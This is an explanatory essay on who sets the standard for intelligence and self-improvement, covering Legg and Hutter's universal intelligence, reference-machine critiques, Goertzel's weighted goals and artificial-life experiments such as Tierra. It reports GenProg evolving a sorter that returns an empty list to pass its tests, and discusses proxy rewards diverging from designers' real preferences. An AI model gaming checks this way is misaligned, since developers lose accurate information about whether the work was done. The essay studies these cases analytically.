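# Should an AI's Developers or Its Environment Define Intelligence, and What Then Counts as Self-Improvement?

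## The question and the ideas it rests on

Most technical definitions of intelligence treat it as success at something, so a more intelligent agent is one that does better. Such a definition needs a standard for measuring that success. Researchers in machine intelligence, artificial life (the study of lifelike processes in software and other artificial media) and reinforcement learning (the training of agents by reward) take that standard from different places. Some take it from the agent's developers, some from the environment in which the agent has to last and function, and some from the agent's own goals. This choice also determines what counts as self-improvement, because a system can only become better by some standard. No single paper started the disagreement, and parts of it appear in all three fields.

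GenProg is a tool that repairs faulty software by evolving it. It makes altered copies of a program, counts how many tests each copy passes, and makes more new copies from the high scorers. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand stories from people who evolve software, reports that MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a program that sometimes failed to sort lists of numbers. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg eventually produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order.

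The second program, from one experiment in *Computational Life* (2024), had no test to pass. The experiment began with random programs on a two-dimensional grid. After a while a program that copied itself appeared, and its copies soon took over the whole grid. Space was limited, so every new copy displaced other code.

It is hard to say whether either program is intelligent. The sorter gets a perfect score on its tests without sorting anything. The copier is of no use to anyone, but it has displaced every program competing with it for memory. It is just as hard to say what would make the next version better. The sorter already passes every test, so a higher score is impossible, but a new version might really sort. A better copier might leave more copies. Suppose a programmer changed the copier so that it could also sort lists, and this slowed its copying. The programmer would call the new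 version an improvement, but faster copiers would eliminate it.

### Agents, rewards and two kinds of fitness

Legg and Hutter (2006) set out much of the vocabulary in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*. The agent is the entity whose intelligence is in question. The environment is whatever the agent faces, from an entire world down to a game of tic-tac-toe. It includes rival agents, so the environment of a program on the grid consists mostly of other programs. An objective is a stated goal or quantity that someone builds, trains or selects an agent to achieve. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent without an objective might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but its intelligence would have no observable consequences.

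Reward is a signal that an agent receives during its lifetime and learns to increase. It lets a trainer convey a goal without language, as treats do with a dog. Legg and Hutter generate the reward inside the environment, but they admit that they do this for convenience. Reward for a particular agent is an interpretation of the universe's state rather than something built into the universe. Giving the agent full control of its reward would not work, because a perfect agent would always award itself the maximum. They write that the most accurate picture has a goal system separate from the agent and the environment. Much of the disagreement over standards concerns where that goal system comes from.

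A fitness function is a rule, written by developers, for scoring candidate agents and choosing which to keep or copy. Lehman and colleagues compare it to the judgement of a horse breeder who mates the fastest horses. Reward guides one agent as it learns, whereas a fitness function selects from a population of agents, which don't need to receive their scores.

The best reward for an agent to learn from can be surprisingly different from the score its developers judge it by. *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) simulated a creature on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness went up by one for each time step on which it was not hungry. Drinking added no fitness, but a thirsty creature could not eat. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions and measured the total fitness the creature gained under each over a lifetime of 75,000 steps.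 The best reward function penalised thirst as well as hunger, as did every other one that beat the best reward based on fitness alone. A creature rewarded only by its developers' score therefore did worse on that score than one that was also penalised for thirst.

Biological fitness here means the number of descendants that a type actually leaves in its environment, with no scorer involved. GenProg's users had their fitness function before the breeding began, and they could have applied it by hand to any sorting program, including one that GenProg never produced. Nobody had such a rule for the grid, so an observer has to let it run and count the copies to learn the copier's biological fitness. The count holds only for that grid, because the same code might leave no copies among faster copiers.

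Philosophers of biology have found problems with this after-the-fact count of offspring. Ramsey and Pence, in *Fitness*, call it "realized fitness" and object that it explains nothing. If fitness is the number of offspring, then "the fitter organisms out-reproduce the less fit" means only that organisms that reproduce more reproduce more. The count also doesn't separate merit from luck. An influential alternative treats fitness as a propensity to leave offspring. An organism may be disposed to leave many and by bad luck leave none, just as a grain of salt is soluble even if it never gets wet.

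Even then, the propensity is hard to reduce to one number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* entry gives an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which one type has two offspring every year and another alternates between one and three. Both average two, but over two years the steady type multiplies by 2 × 2 = 4 and the alternating type by 1 × 3 = 3. A propensity exists before any offspring are counted, but nobody wrote it as a rule, and biologists have to estimate it from what organisms do.

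In *Creativity in Evolution*, Tim Taylor, a researcher in artificial life, draws a related distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic selection. In extrinsic selection, a fitness function defined from outside determines which individuals are selected. Adami (1995) likewise calls the mechanism that determines fitness in conventional adaptive systems "extraneous to the system itself". Intrinsic selection has no such mechanism. Individuals compete for something they need to survive and spread, such as memory or processor time, as they do in Tierra, a well-known world of self-copying programs. An individual's fitness then depends on its rivals and changes as they come and go.

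One recent experiment used both kinds of selection at once. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) started with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each and gave them polynomials to evaluate. If a program answered correctly, its chance of being picked to interact with another program rose from 0.3 to 1. During an interaction, a program could copy itself over its partner, but its own code had to do the copying. Correct answers therefore gave a program more chances to reproduce but did not guarantee that it would. Programs that could copy themselves overwrote those that could not, no matter how well the latter evaluated polynomials.

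The first copiers to spread needed all 32 bytes for copying, which left no room for arithmetic. As they took over, the number of polynomials solved fell. It recovered and grew only when a copier that needed just a few bytes replaced them. The first copiers were therefore a success by biological fitness, even though they made the population worse by the researchers' test.

### Why the word "intelligence" invites the dispute

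We can't tell from ordinary usage which of these standards to apply. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some seventy definitions, and a few short ones show how much they vary. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel defines intelligence as "achieving complex goals in complex environments", while the World Book Encyclopedia defines it as "the ability to adapt to the environment". The psychologist Edwin Boring held that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure. The psychologist Robert Sternberg defined "successful intelligence" as "your skill in achieving whatever it is you want to attain".

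Goertzel's definition doesn't specify whose goals count. The encyclopedia's could count the copier as intelligent. Boring's lets whoever writes the test decide, which is how the empty-list sorter got its perfect score, and Sternberg's excludes both programs unless a program can want something. Legg and Hutter think that many of the definitions, suitably interpreted, mean the same thing. Their own, which they also turned into a formula called universal intelligence, measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" but doesn't specify who chooses the goals.

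Expert opinion leans slightly towards adaptation. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, cites a survey in which researchers and engineers judged nine definitions. The most popular, with 56% agreeing or strongly agreeing, was AI researcher Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. But Wang's idea of adaptation includes changing the environment to suit the agent's desires, so his definition still involves goals.

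Chen also draws on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who addressed a similar dispute over the word "probability". Carnap found that some people meant the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis and others meant how often something happens in the long run, and he concluded that no broader concept covers both. He thought we should judge proposed definitions of vague terms by how well they serve science, not by whether they are true. "Intelligence" may likewise be two concepts, one about goals and one about fitting one's surroundings, although Chen still hopes for a single definition that suits both humans and machines.

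*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes another approach, which is to measure the computational capacity that makes achieving goals possible, without specifying the goals. This may work for capacity. But the paper also describes how people judge intelligence informally, which includes looking for many different, correct responses, and judging a response "correct" requires a standard.

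### Three questions that are often run together

We can ask who or what sets the standard for intelligence, whether that standard stays fixed, and whether the agent itself pursues it. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (Hamidi and Deacon, 2025) contrasts AI research, where an engineer provides the reward function, with animals, whose motives researchers ultimately trace to evolution. The developers' standard can mean either what they really prefer or the approximation of it that their AI optimises. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models this distinction with a designer, an agent and an environment. A function $r^*$ represents the designer's real preferences, which are too complex to specify exactly, so the agent optimises an approximate proxy, $\hat{r}$. GenProg's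 testers, for example, wanted sorted lists, but their proxy checked for numbers out of order, so an empty list satisfies $\hat{r}$ but not $r^*$.

A developer's test can get harder over time even when its rules are fixed. In an experiment that Taylor describes, the computer scientist Danny Hillis bred sorting programs together with the lists that tested them. The programs scored by sorting the lists correctly, and the lists scored when the programs failed to sort them. Hillis had fixed these rules, but the lists became harder to sort, and the resulting programs were consistently better and faster than ones bred on a fixed set of lists. An environment can also keep favoring the same trait. When Cicala and colleagues removed the effect of the polynomials on interaction, compact copiers still displaced bulky ones because their copying code survived random mutation more often, though the change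 took longer.

Whether the agent pursues the standard is the easiest of the three to overlook. Neither story requires the sorter to aim at passing tests or the copier to aim at spreading. Hamidi and Deacon make a similar point about living things. They call self-persistence an organism's terminal goal but argue that it is not a quantity to maximise, because an organism either lasts long enough to replicate or does not.

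A reinforcement-learning agent comes closer to pursuing its standard, since it learns to increase its reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out and questions the field's "reward hypothesis", which treats every goal as the maximisation of some reward. But training on a reward does not guarantee that the agent aims at it. *Reward Function Design* explains that actor-critic agents, a common type, judge complex plans by a learned estimate of value rather than by the reward function. Training moves this estimate towards the true reward, but the two diverge in situations unlike those in training.

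The main views of intelligence differ first on what sets the standard. On one view, an agent is intelligent to the extent that it achieves its developers' stated objectives. On another, it is intelligent to the extent that it persists and functions in its environment, whether or not anyone wanted it to. On a third, it is intelligent to the extent that it attains its own goals, and only this view requires the agent to have goals.

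## The case for an objective chosen by the developers

GenProg's empty list counts as a failure only because its users wanted sorted lists. On the first view of intelligence, every artificial system likewise does well or badly only at what people built it to do. Without a stated goal, its behavior would be neither a success nor a failure.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, draw the same link from psychology. They reviewed ten psychologists' definitions of human intelligence and found that the definitions relate it to an ability to succeed or "profit", which implies some objective. They also mention survival and number of offspring as possible measures of success, and remark that bacteria might then be the most intelligent life on earth. This counts against those measures only for readers who already think that bacteria are not intelligent. But a developer would still want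 some other measure, because a company that needs a better translation program learns little from the number of copies in existence.

A goal also makes comparison possible. We can't say whether a chess program is more intelligent than a translation program until we choose a set of tasks to test both on. IQ tests avoid this problem by comparing people with one another, but Legg and Hutter point out that this would work badly for machines, because some may outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the average would shift whenever the technology changed. Legg and Hutter want a score that depends only on the agent.

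Developers also need a goal to tell whether their own changes are improvements. Suppose an engineer changes a chess program so that it moves faster but loses more often. The change improves the program if it is meant for quick casual games, but makes it worse if it is meant for tournaments.

An intelligent choice can still fail on a single occasion. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. A player who answers "Yes" wins the note, and one who answers "No" loses it. After a dozen rounds any intelligent player would keep answering "Yes", but the man plans to shoot anyone who says it in the thirteenth round. A dim player who never noticed the pattern might say "No" and live. The intelligent choice is the one we would expect to work best given what the player knows, so a measure of intelligence has to average over many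 situations. Philosophers of biology similarly redefined fitness as an organism's propensity to leave offspring, rather than the number it actually leaves.

### Universal intelligence, term by term

Legg and Hutter turned this idea into a formula. In each round, the environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess earns 1 and a wrong guess earns 0. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right in half the rounds. If they are heavily biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess.

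Adding up the rewards requires deciding how to weigh early rewards against late ones. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn with one that averages 0.2 for its first 80 turns, while it explores, and then earns 1 per turn. After 100 turns the first agent has about 90 and the second has 36. The second catches up at turn 640 and leads from then on, so which agent is better depends on the weighting. To avoid picking a discount rate, Legg and Hutter considered only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so each environment determines how its rewards are spread over time.

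An agent's value in an environment is the total reward it can expect there. Universal intelligence combines these values:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's value in it. $E$ is the set of all computable environments that respect the limit on total reward. The sum, $\Upsilon(\pi)$, is the agent's universal intelligence.

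$K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. A long record of coin tosses almost always has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it. A program's length depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter have to choose a reference machine, a universal computer on which all the programs run.

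The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ weights the environment in the total, and each extra bit of program length halves it. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests often rely on this principle. If a test asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8, the right answer is 10, although a polynomial also fits all four numbers and continues with 58. An agent that prefers simple explanations will tend to do well when simple environments have most of the weight.

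A simple environment is not necessarily easy. Legg and Hutter describe an extremely complex environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does. It still gets a low weight, because the weights depend on complexity rather than difficulty.

The formula ranks some familiar agents in a plausible order. An agent that acts at random ranks near the bottom. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, because it excels in one environment and fails in nearly all the others. A basic learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations outranks Deep Blue. A learner that remembers two steps instead of one does better, and one that also plans two steps ahead does better still. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment, weighs each by its simplicity and by the evidence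 so far, and takes the action with the greatest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI or work out $K$ exactly, so the formula is a definition and not a practical test. Legg and Hutter suggest approximating it by trying agents on a large sample of randomly generated environments.

Only results count in this scheme. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by looking up each reply in a gigantic table, and many people feel such a machine would not be intelligent. Legg and Hutter reply that they do not care how a machine gets a high score, because they aim to build powerful and flexible machines.

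### A worked example

Suppose there are only two environments. The shortest program for the first is 2 bits long, so its weight is $2^{-2} = 1/4$. The shortest program for the second is 4 bits long, so its weight is $2^{-4} = 1/16$. Agent A's expected reward is 0.9 in the first environment and 0.1 in the second. Agent B's is 0.5 in the first and 0.9 in the second.

$$\Upsilon(A) = \tfrac{1}{4}(0.9) + \tfrac{1}{16}(0.1) \approx 0.231$$

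$$\Upsilon(B) = \tfrac{1}{4}(0.5) + \tfrac{1}{16}(0.9) \approx 0.181$$

A is therefore the more intelligent agent. If the code lengths were swapped, B would be more intelligent by a wide margin, even though both agents would behave the same way and earn the same rewards.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the first environment | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Reward in the second environment | 0.1 | 0.9 |
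| Score with code lengths 2 and 4 | 0.231 | 0.181 |
| Score with code lengths 4 and 2 | 0.081 | 0.256 |

A leads by 0.4 in the first environment, and B leads by 0.8 in the second. With equal weights, B wins. A wins only if the first environment has more than twice the weight of the second, which means the first environment's program must be more than one bit shorter. If it is exactly one bit shorter, the agents tie.

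### Who sets the standard in this formula

Universal intelligence depends on someone's decisions about which environments to include, what each one rewards and which reference machine to use. This is true even though the example has no developer and the rewards come from the environments, which seems to place the measure closer to the view that the environment sets the standard. Legg and Hutter write that fully defining the environment is enough to test an agent in any given way. A developer who wants a good chess player can therefore write an environment that rewards winning at chess.

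The word "environment" is therefore misleading. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range*, one participant points out that each environment includes the goal, so "task" would be an accurate name for it. The environment also includes the agent's body, to which the agent only sends instructions. By contrast, the grid of self-copying programs in *Computational Life* has no rewards, so a program there has no universal intelligence score until an observer decides what on the grid should count as reward.

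The measure falls between the two views because the environment provides the reward during the test, but a theorist chooses the environments and their weights beforehand.

Another participant in the same discussion raises a difficulty for any definition based on success. If being intelligent means doing well across the chosen environments, then more intelligence can never be a disadvantage overall, which the participant would rather leave as an open question. For instance, an agent that can prove it is not very clever may sometimes earn more trust from others and so do better, but it seems odd to call it the cleverer agent for that reason. Philosophers of biology make a similar complaint about realized fitness. Defenders of the formula can reply that it does not define intelligence by the outcome of any one encounter, and that proving oneself dim would have to help across most of the weighted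 environments to raise the score much. Such cases then matter less, though they can still occur.

### How far the ranking depends on the reference machine

In the worked example, swapping two code lengths reversed the result. Using a different reference machine can cause such a swap, because a program that is long in one language may be short in another.

The choice of machine can matter more for universal intelligence than for many other uses of code length, because universal intelligence uses code lengths as exponents. Any universal machine can simulate any other with a translation program, so switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to every code length. A few hundred extra bits are negligible for a string of a trillion digits, but ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by 1,024, and the change can be different for each environment. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that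 the relative intelligence of agents can change with the machine. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple, and they found that the order of their simple agents was not particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine.

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed that an unnatural choice of universal machine can give half of all the possible weight to any environment. For chess, Hibbard's method would be to build a machine on which the one-bit program "1" produces chess and every other useful program has to begin with a long row of zeros. Chess then has a weight of 1/2. If the row has ten zeros, all other environments together have a weight of at most 1/1,024. The machine is still universal, since it can run any program after the zeros. But with this machine, Deep Blue easily outranks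 the basic learner that ranked above it under Legg and Hutter's assumptions.

Leike and Hutter (2015) went further in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, where they describe their results as "entirely negative". Hutter had helped to create the measure. They use a slightly different version of the formula, with discounted rewards, but the idea is the same.

They first consider AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score. They construct an environment in which rewards depend only on the agent's first action. If the agent starts with the action AIXI would take, it never receives any reward, and if it starts with any other action, it receives the maximum reward forever. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment almost all the weight. AIXI's score falls as close to zero as they like, and every agent that starts differently scores close to one. AIXI is still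 the best agent when the measure uses AIXI's own reference machine, but it is close to the worst under the new one, even though the formula and the set of environments are the same.

The choice of machine can also make almost any agent look close to optimal. Given an agent that a computer could run, one can construct an environment that behaves normally as long as the player acts exactly as that agent would, but gives no reward after the first departure. If the machine gives this environment enough weight, no other agent can score noticeably higher than the chosen one. This works even for an agent that does nothing. Its score may be low, but then the highest score any agent can get is low too. If only a limited number of turns count, there is a machine on which every agent gets the same score.

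Without the weights, one agent would rank above another only if it did at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter proved that this never happens when the set contains all computable environments. For any two agents that differ in the rewards they earn, some environment rewards the first and punishes the second from the moment they choose different actions. Ranking agents therefore requires weights, and the weights depend on the machine.

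These theorems show only what a badly chosen machine can do, and nobody would choose Hibbard's chess machine by accident. But the measure was supposed to be free of cultural and human bias because computation is the same everywhere, and defending that claim now requires a way to tell natural machines from unnatural ones. Leike and Hutter discuss Markus Müller's attempt to do this based on how easily machines simulate each other, which failed because the probability distribution he was looking for does not exist. Another idea is to accept only machines that translate easily to and from a standard one, but then someone has to choose the standard machine. This test also may not be very strict. By Leike and Hutter's figures, if the margin of error is a thousandth, about ten extra bits are enough to run the ordinary machine on one that punishes every departure from a chosen policy.

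Leike and Hutter conclude that the intelligence score is "entirely subjective". That is a little strong, since anyone who accepts a particular reference machine gets a definite answer. But the score depends on that choice more seriously than most measurements depend on their units. Switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit keeps temperatures in the same order, whereas switching reference machines can reverse the order of the scores.

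### Why equal weights do not help

Infinitely many environments cannot all have equal weight, even though that might seem fairest. But Hibbard also devised a finite version of the measure, in which each environment is a machine with a limited number of internal states, and all machines with the same number of states have the same weight. Hibbard thinks this is a reasonable picture of the physical world, citing an estimate that the universe contains at most $10^{90}$ bits of information.

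Giving every environment equal weight makes every agent equally intelligent. The smallest case has one turn, two possible actions, left and right, and a reward of either 0 or 1. There are four possible environments. One rewards both actions, one rewards neither, one rewards only left and one rewards only right. An agent that goes left gets a reward of 1 in two of the four, and so does an agent that goes right, so every agent averages 1/2.

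Hibbard proved the same for longer interactions, provided that an environment never returns to an earlier state. For every environment that gives a reward of 1 for a certain action in a certain state, there is an otherwise identical environment that gives 0. An agent cannot tell the two apart until it has acted, and by then it cannot return to that state. Its gains in one environment cancel its losses in the other, so its score is the average of the possible rewards. If states could repeat, an agent could learn from its first visit and do better on the second. Hibbard argues that the universe as a whole never repeats a state, because of the second law of thermodynamics.

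This is a version of David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorem, under which all optimisation algorithms perform equally well on average over all finite environments. The theorem rules out a measure that ranks agents without favouring some environments over others. It does not show that intelligence is an illusion, because in Hibbard's equal mixture an environment's past gives no information about its future, so an intelligent agent has nothing to learn.

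This supports the claim, made by people who think developers should set the standard, that someone has to choose. It also means that the choice can't be neutral, and the case for favoring simple environments is weaker than it first appears. Hibbard observes that Occam's razor is a preference for short answers, while the programs in Legg and Hutter's formula serve as questions. Longer programs are harder questions, so arguably they should count for more. With an infinite number of environments, the weights have to shrink eventually, but a measure that uses a finite number could give complex environments the greatest weight.

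Hibbard proposes writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numbers and arithmetic, and limiting the length of these programs. In short programs of this kind, similar actions tend to have similar effects, so agents can apply what they learned in one situation to others like it, as people do. The developer still chooses the tests, but Hibbard says he intends this design to bias the measure towards environments like the physical world, where people use their intelligence.

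### Goertzel's explicit goals and environments

Ben Goertzel accepts that a choice is unavoidable and puts it into the definition. Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, starts from the fact that humans and practical AI systems are partly general and partly specialised for particular goals and surroundings. "Pragmatic general intelligence" is an agent's ability to achieve goals in environments, relative to an assumed distribution over both. The full formula appears again in Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*:

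$$\Pi(\pi) = \sum_{\mu,\,g,\,T} \nu(\mu)\,\gamma(g,\mu)\,\tau_{g,\mu}(|T|)\,V^{\pi}_{\mu,g,T}$$

$\nu(\mu)$ is the weight of an environment, and it can be anything, so simpler environments need not get more weight. $\gamma(g,\mu)$ is the weight of goal $g$ in that environment. $T$ is a length of time, and $\tau$ is 1 if it makes sense to judge the goal over that length of time and 0 otherwise. $V$ is the agent's expected reward for pursuing the goal during that time. The agent receives its goals as a separate input, and the current goal determines the reward.

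Suppose a cleaning robot in an apartment is judged over one evening on two goals, cleaning the floor and keeping quiet. Robot A scores 0.9 for cleaning and 0.2 for quiet, and robot B scores 0.6 and 0.8. If cleaning has a weight of 0.8 and quiet has 0.2, A wins by 0.76 to 0.64. If the weights are equal, B wins by 0.70 to 0.55. The apartment is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how much somebody values each goal. In Legg and Hutter's formula, the same apartment would have to appear as two environments, one for each goal, and the goal with the shorter program would get more weight, which few people would accept as a reason to favor cleaning over quiet or the reverse.

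Goertzel also defines an "efficient" version, which divides the reward by the computing resources that the agent used. If A needs 10 units for the evening and B needs 5, B scores higher, by 0.128 to 0.076, even with the weights that favour cleaning. Legg and Hutter disagree with this kind of adjustment. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we would not call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They think efficiency matters for building agents but does not belong in the definition of intelligence. The dispute over standards is therefore about whether to count computing resources as well as which goals to count.

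A third quantity measures breadth, which is high when an agent's efficient successes are spread evenly over many combinations of goal, environment and time. Goertzel can therefore measure how general an agent is separately from how well it performs, whereas universal intelligence combines both in a single number.

### Whether a declared choice is better than a hidden one

A good argument for Goertzel's approach is that every measure contains a choice of goals and environments, so it is better to state that choice. A tenant who thinks that 0.2 is too little weight for quiet can say so, and can see at once what a different weight would do. Under universal intelligence, the same tenant would have to argue about programming languages. Hibbard's chess machine is a stronger example, because its bias is a rule about rows of zeros, which a reader could easily mistake for a technical detail.

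But stating a choice doesn't justify it. Goertzel's formula accepts any distribution, including one that gives all the weight to chess. A company could publish a distribution that suits its own product and then correctly claim to have built the most intelligent system by that measure. The theorems about reference machines apply even more easily here, because developers can set the weights directly instead of constructing a strange computer to get them.

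Openness also does not fully restore the comparisons that made a stated goal attractive. Two companies can compare their agents if they accept the same distribution, but if they use different ones, each can be right about its own ranking. Agreeing on a short list of environments would partly solve this, even without agreement on their weights. In the worked example, an agent that earned 0.4 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second would lose to agent B under any weights. Leike and Hutter's theorem rules out such clear victories over the set of all computable environments, but they may be common on a short list, in which case many disagreements about weights would not change the result.

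A declared objective can also be wrong, as GenProg's tests were, although open tests make the mistake easier to find.

Goertzel doubts that any declared list of goals captures intelligence completely. In his view, intelligence is open-ended, no single number measures it, and skill at achieving goals is one of its several aspects. In an earlier essay, *Are Prediction and Reward Relevant to Superintelligences?* (2012), Goertzel suggests that maximising reward may be a habit of "early-stage minds" living in material scarcity. The essay also quotes a comment by Matt Mahoney that evolution, humanity and the internet already exceed a human brain in knowledge and computing power. Mahoney does not think these systems can be modelled as reward-seeking learners, except perhaps evolution. Goertzel calls these thoughts speculative. They count against treating a high score on stated goals as the whole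 meaning of intelligence, but not against using such goals to judge a cleaning robot.

The reply therefore works as advice to developers, who have a purpose in mind and should state it. It works less well as a general theory of intelligence, because it leaves open which distribution to declare. Developers can choose the goals based on what they want, but to choose the environments they need to know where the agent will operate and what it will encounter there.

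## The case for letting the environment set the standard

If developers have to study an agent's surroundings before they can write a good test for it, they could skip the test and watch how the agent does there. People who let the environment set the standard go further and hold that an agent is intelligent to the extent that it persists and functions in its environment, whether or not anyone scores it.

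Natural evolution is a precedent for this view. It is the only process we know to have produced human intelligence, and Channon and Damper (2000) point out in *Towards the evolutionary emergence of increasingly complex advantageous behaviours* that it has no explicit evaluation function. Nobody specified in advance what humans should be able to do. Organisms interact with their surroundings and with each other, and some ways of behaving persist while others die out.

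Evolution shows that intelligence can arise without a scorer. We can infer little from it about how often this happens, because it is a single case and we could only have evolved on a planet where it did. Evolution also doesn't settle what intelligence is, since a process can produce something intelligent without defining what counts as intelligent.

A second argument is that a written objective can produce only what its author foresaw. Channon and Damper argue that selection by a fitness function, which they call "artificial selection", can select only for what someone has specified. For complex abilities, the specification may be as hard to write as the solution. They cite a failed attempt by Zaera, Cliff and Bruten in 1996 to breed simulated fish that swim in schools, which real fish do although nobody defined schooling for them. The three researchers attributed the failure to the difficulty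 of writing a function that captures schooling, and concluded that writing one can be at least as hard as designing the fish's control system by hand.

Channon and Damper also describe a 1987 experiment by Sannier and Goodman, in which simulated creatures fed on two farms whose summers came at different times. Creatures gained strength by eating and lost it over time. They reproduced above one level of strength and died below another. A farm yielded less after a season in which the creatures ate too much or too little of its food. Two types of creature appeared that nobody had specified. "Farmers" stayed on one farm all year, and "nomads" travelled between the farms to catch both summers. The farmers could live without the nomads, but the nomads needed the farmers to keep the farms from being neglected between visits.

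Fitness functions produce surprises too, such as GenProg's empty list. Channon and Damper accept this, but they think such surprises only reveal what the experimenter didn't know. A clearer distinction is that a fitness function fixes what counts as success. GenProg's programs could pass the tests in a way nobody expected, but only passing the tests counted. On the farms, by contrast, the presence of one type made a new way of life possible for another.

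### Tierra

The best-known attempt to create such a process in a computer is Tierra, which the biologist Thomas Ray describes in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*. Tierra's programs compete for processor time, which corresponds to energy, and for memory, which corresponds to living space.

Ray began each run by putting one program, the ancestor, into a memory with room for about 60,000 instructions. The ancestor was 80 instructions long and did nothing but copy itself. It searched for the patterns that marked its beginning and end, calculated its length from their positions, reserved that much memory and copied itself there one instruction at a time. The first copy took 839 steps to make and then ran as a separate program. After about 400,000 steps, when there were about 375 programs and the memory was 80% full, a routine called the reaper started deleting programs.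 It generally deleted the oldest first, although a program that made errors moved up the queue.

The system also made random mistakes. It flipped a bit about once in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and it occasionally executed an instruction slightly wrongly. A type of program became common only by leaving many copies, because the system never scored programs.

Programs could not overwrite one another, but they could run one another's code, which made parasites possible. In the ancestor, the pattern that marked the copying routine differed by one bit from the pattern that marked the end of the program. If a mutation flipped that bit, the program measured itself as 45 instructions long, and its offspring lacked the copying routine. The offspring could not reproduce alone, but when it searched for the missing routine, it could find a neighbour's and run that to copy itself. It had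 35 fewer instructions to copy than the ancestor. Parasites usually appeared within the first few million steps. They did not eliminate their hosts, because parasites with no host nearby died without reproducing, and the hosts then recovered.

Programs of 79 instructions appeared next, and some of them resisted parasites. When Ray put a 45-instruction parasite between two of the resistant programs, it reproduced a little and then disappeared. The same parasite survived indefinitely with the ancestor. A 51-instruction parasite later overcame the resistance.

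Some of the 80-instruction programs not only resisted parasites but exploited them. When a parasite ran their copying routine, it lost its record of its own position and length and acquired the host's instead, so its processor then made copies of the host. Ray calls these programs hyper-parasites, and they drove the parasites to extinction. The remaining programs were close relatives, and 61-instruction programs spread among them. These could reproduce only beside others like themselves, because each relied on its neighbour's code to complete a jump. Then 27-instruction "cheaters" appeared between the neighbours and captured the processor during the jump. The whole sequence took about a billion steps.

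The programs also became more efficient. In runs that favoured short programs, the shortest had 22 instructions and copied itself in 146 steps, making it 5.75 times as efficient as the ancestor. Other runs got stuck at 27 or 30 instructions. At the end of a run of fifteen billion steps, Ray found a 36-instruction program that copied three instructions on each pass through its copying loop instead of one, so it spent fewer steps on checking and repeating the loop. Human programmers also use this technique, called loop unrolling.

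### Ray's argument against fitness functions

In most evolutionary simulations, the candidates are inert data and the simulator copies whichever ones meet its criteria, which someone has to write before the run begins. Ray complains that the organisms in such systems "are not free to invent their own fitness functions." A simulation doesn't need these criteria if its programs copy themselves.

"Invent" is a metaphor here, since no program in Tierra plans anything. A new type changes which traits help the others to leave copies. At first only efficient copying helped. Once there were parasites, it also helped to resist them, and once some programs were resistant, it helped parasites to have a way around that resistance.

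Suppose Ray had instead scored each program on how fast it copied itself in isolation. The parasite would have scored zero, because it can't copy itself alone. Resistance to parasites would have earned nothing, and hyper-parasites would have had no parasites to exploit. Ray could have written a scoring function that rewarded parasitism, but only if he had already thought of parasitism.

However, removing the scorer is not enough to produce this kind of history. *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1997) describes Evita, a similar world of self-copying programs in which the researchers deliberately blocked parasitism. Evita has no fitness function either, but every significant adaptation was a change in how quickly programs reproduced. Tierra's variety came from how its programs could affect one another.

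### Packard's model and Taylor's account

Taylor (1999), in *From Artificial Evolution to Artificial Life*, traces experiments like Tierra back to Nils Barricelli, who began evolving patterns of numbers on a computer in 1953. Taylor's distinction between extrinsic and intrinsic selection follows one that Norman Packard drew in the late 1980s between extrinsic and intrinsic adaptation.

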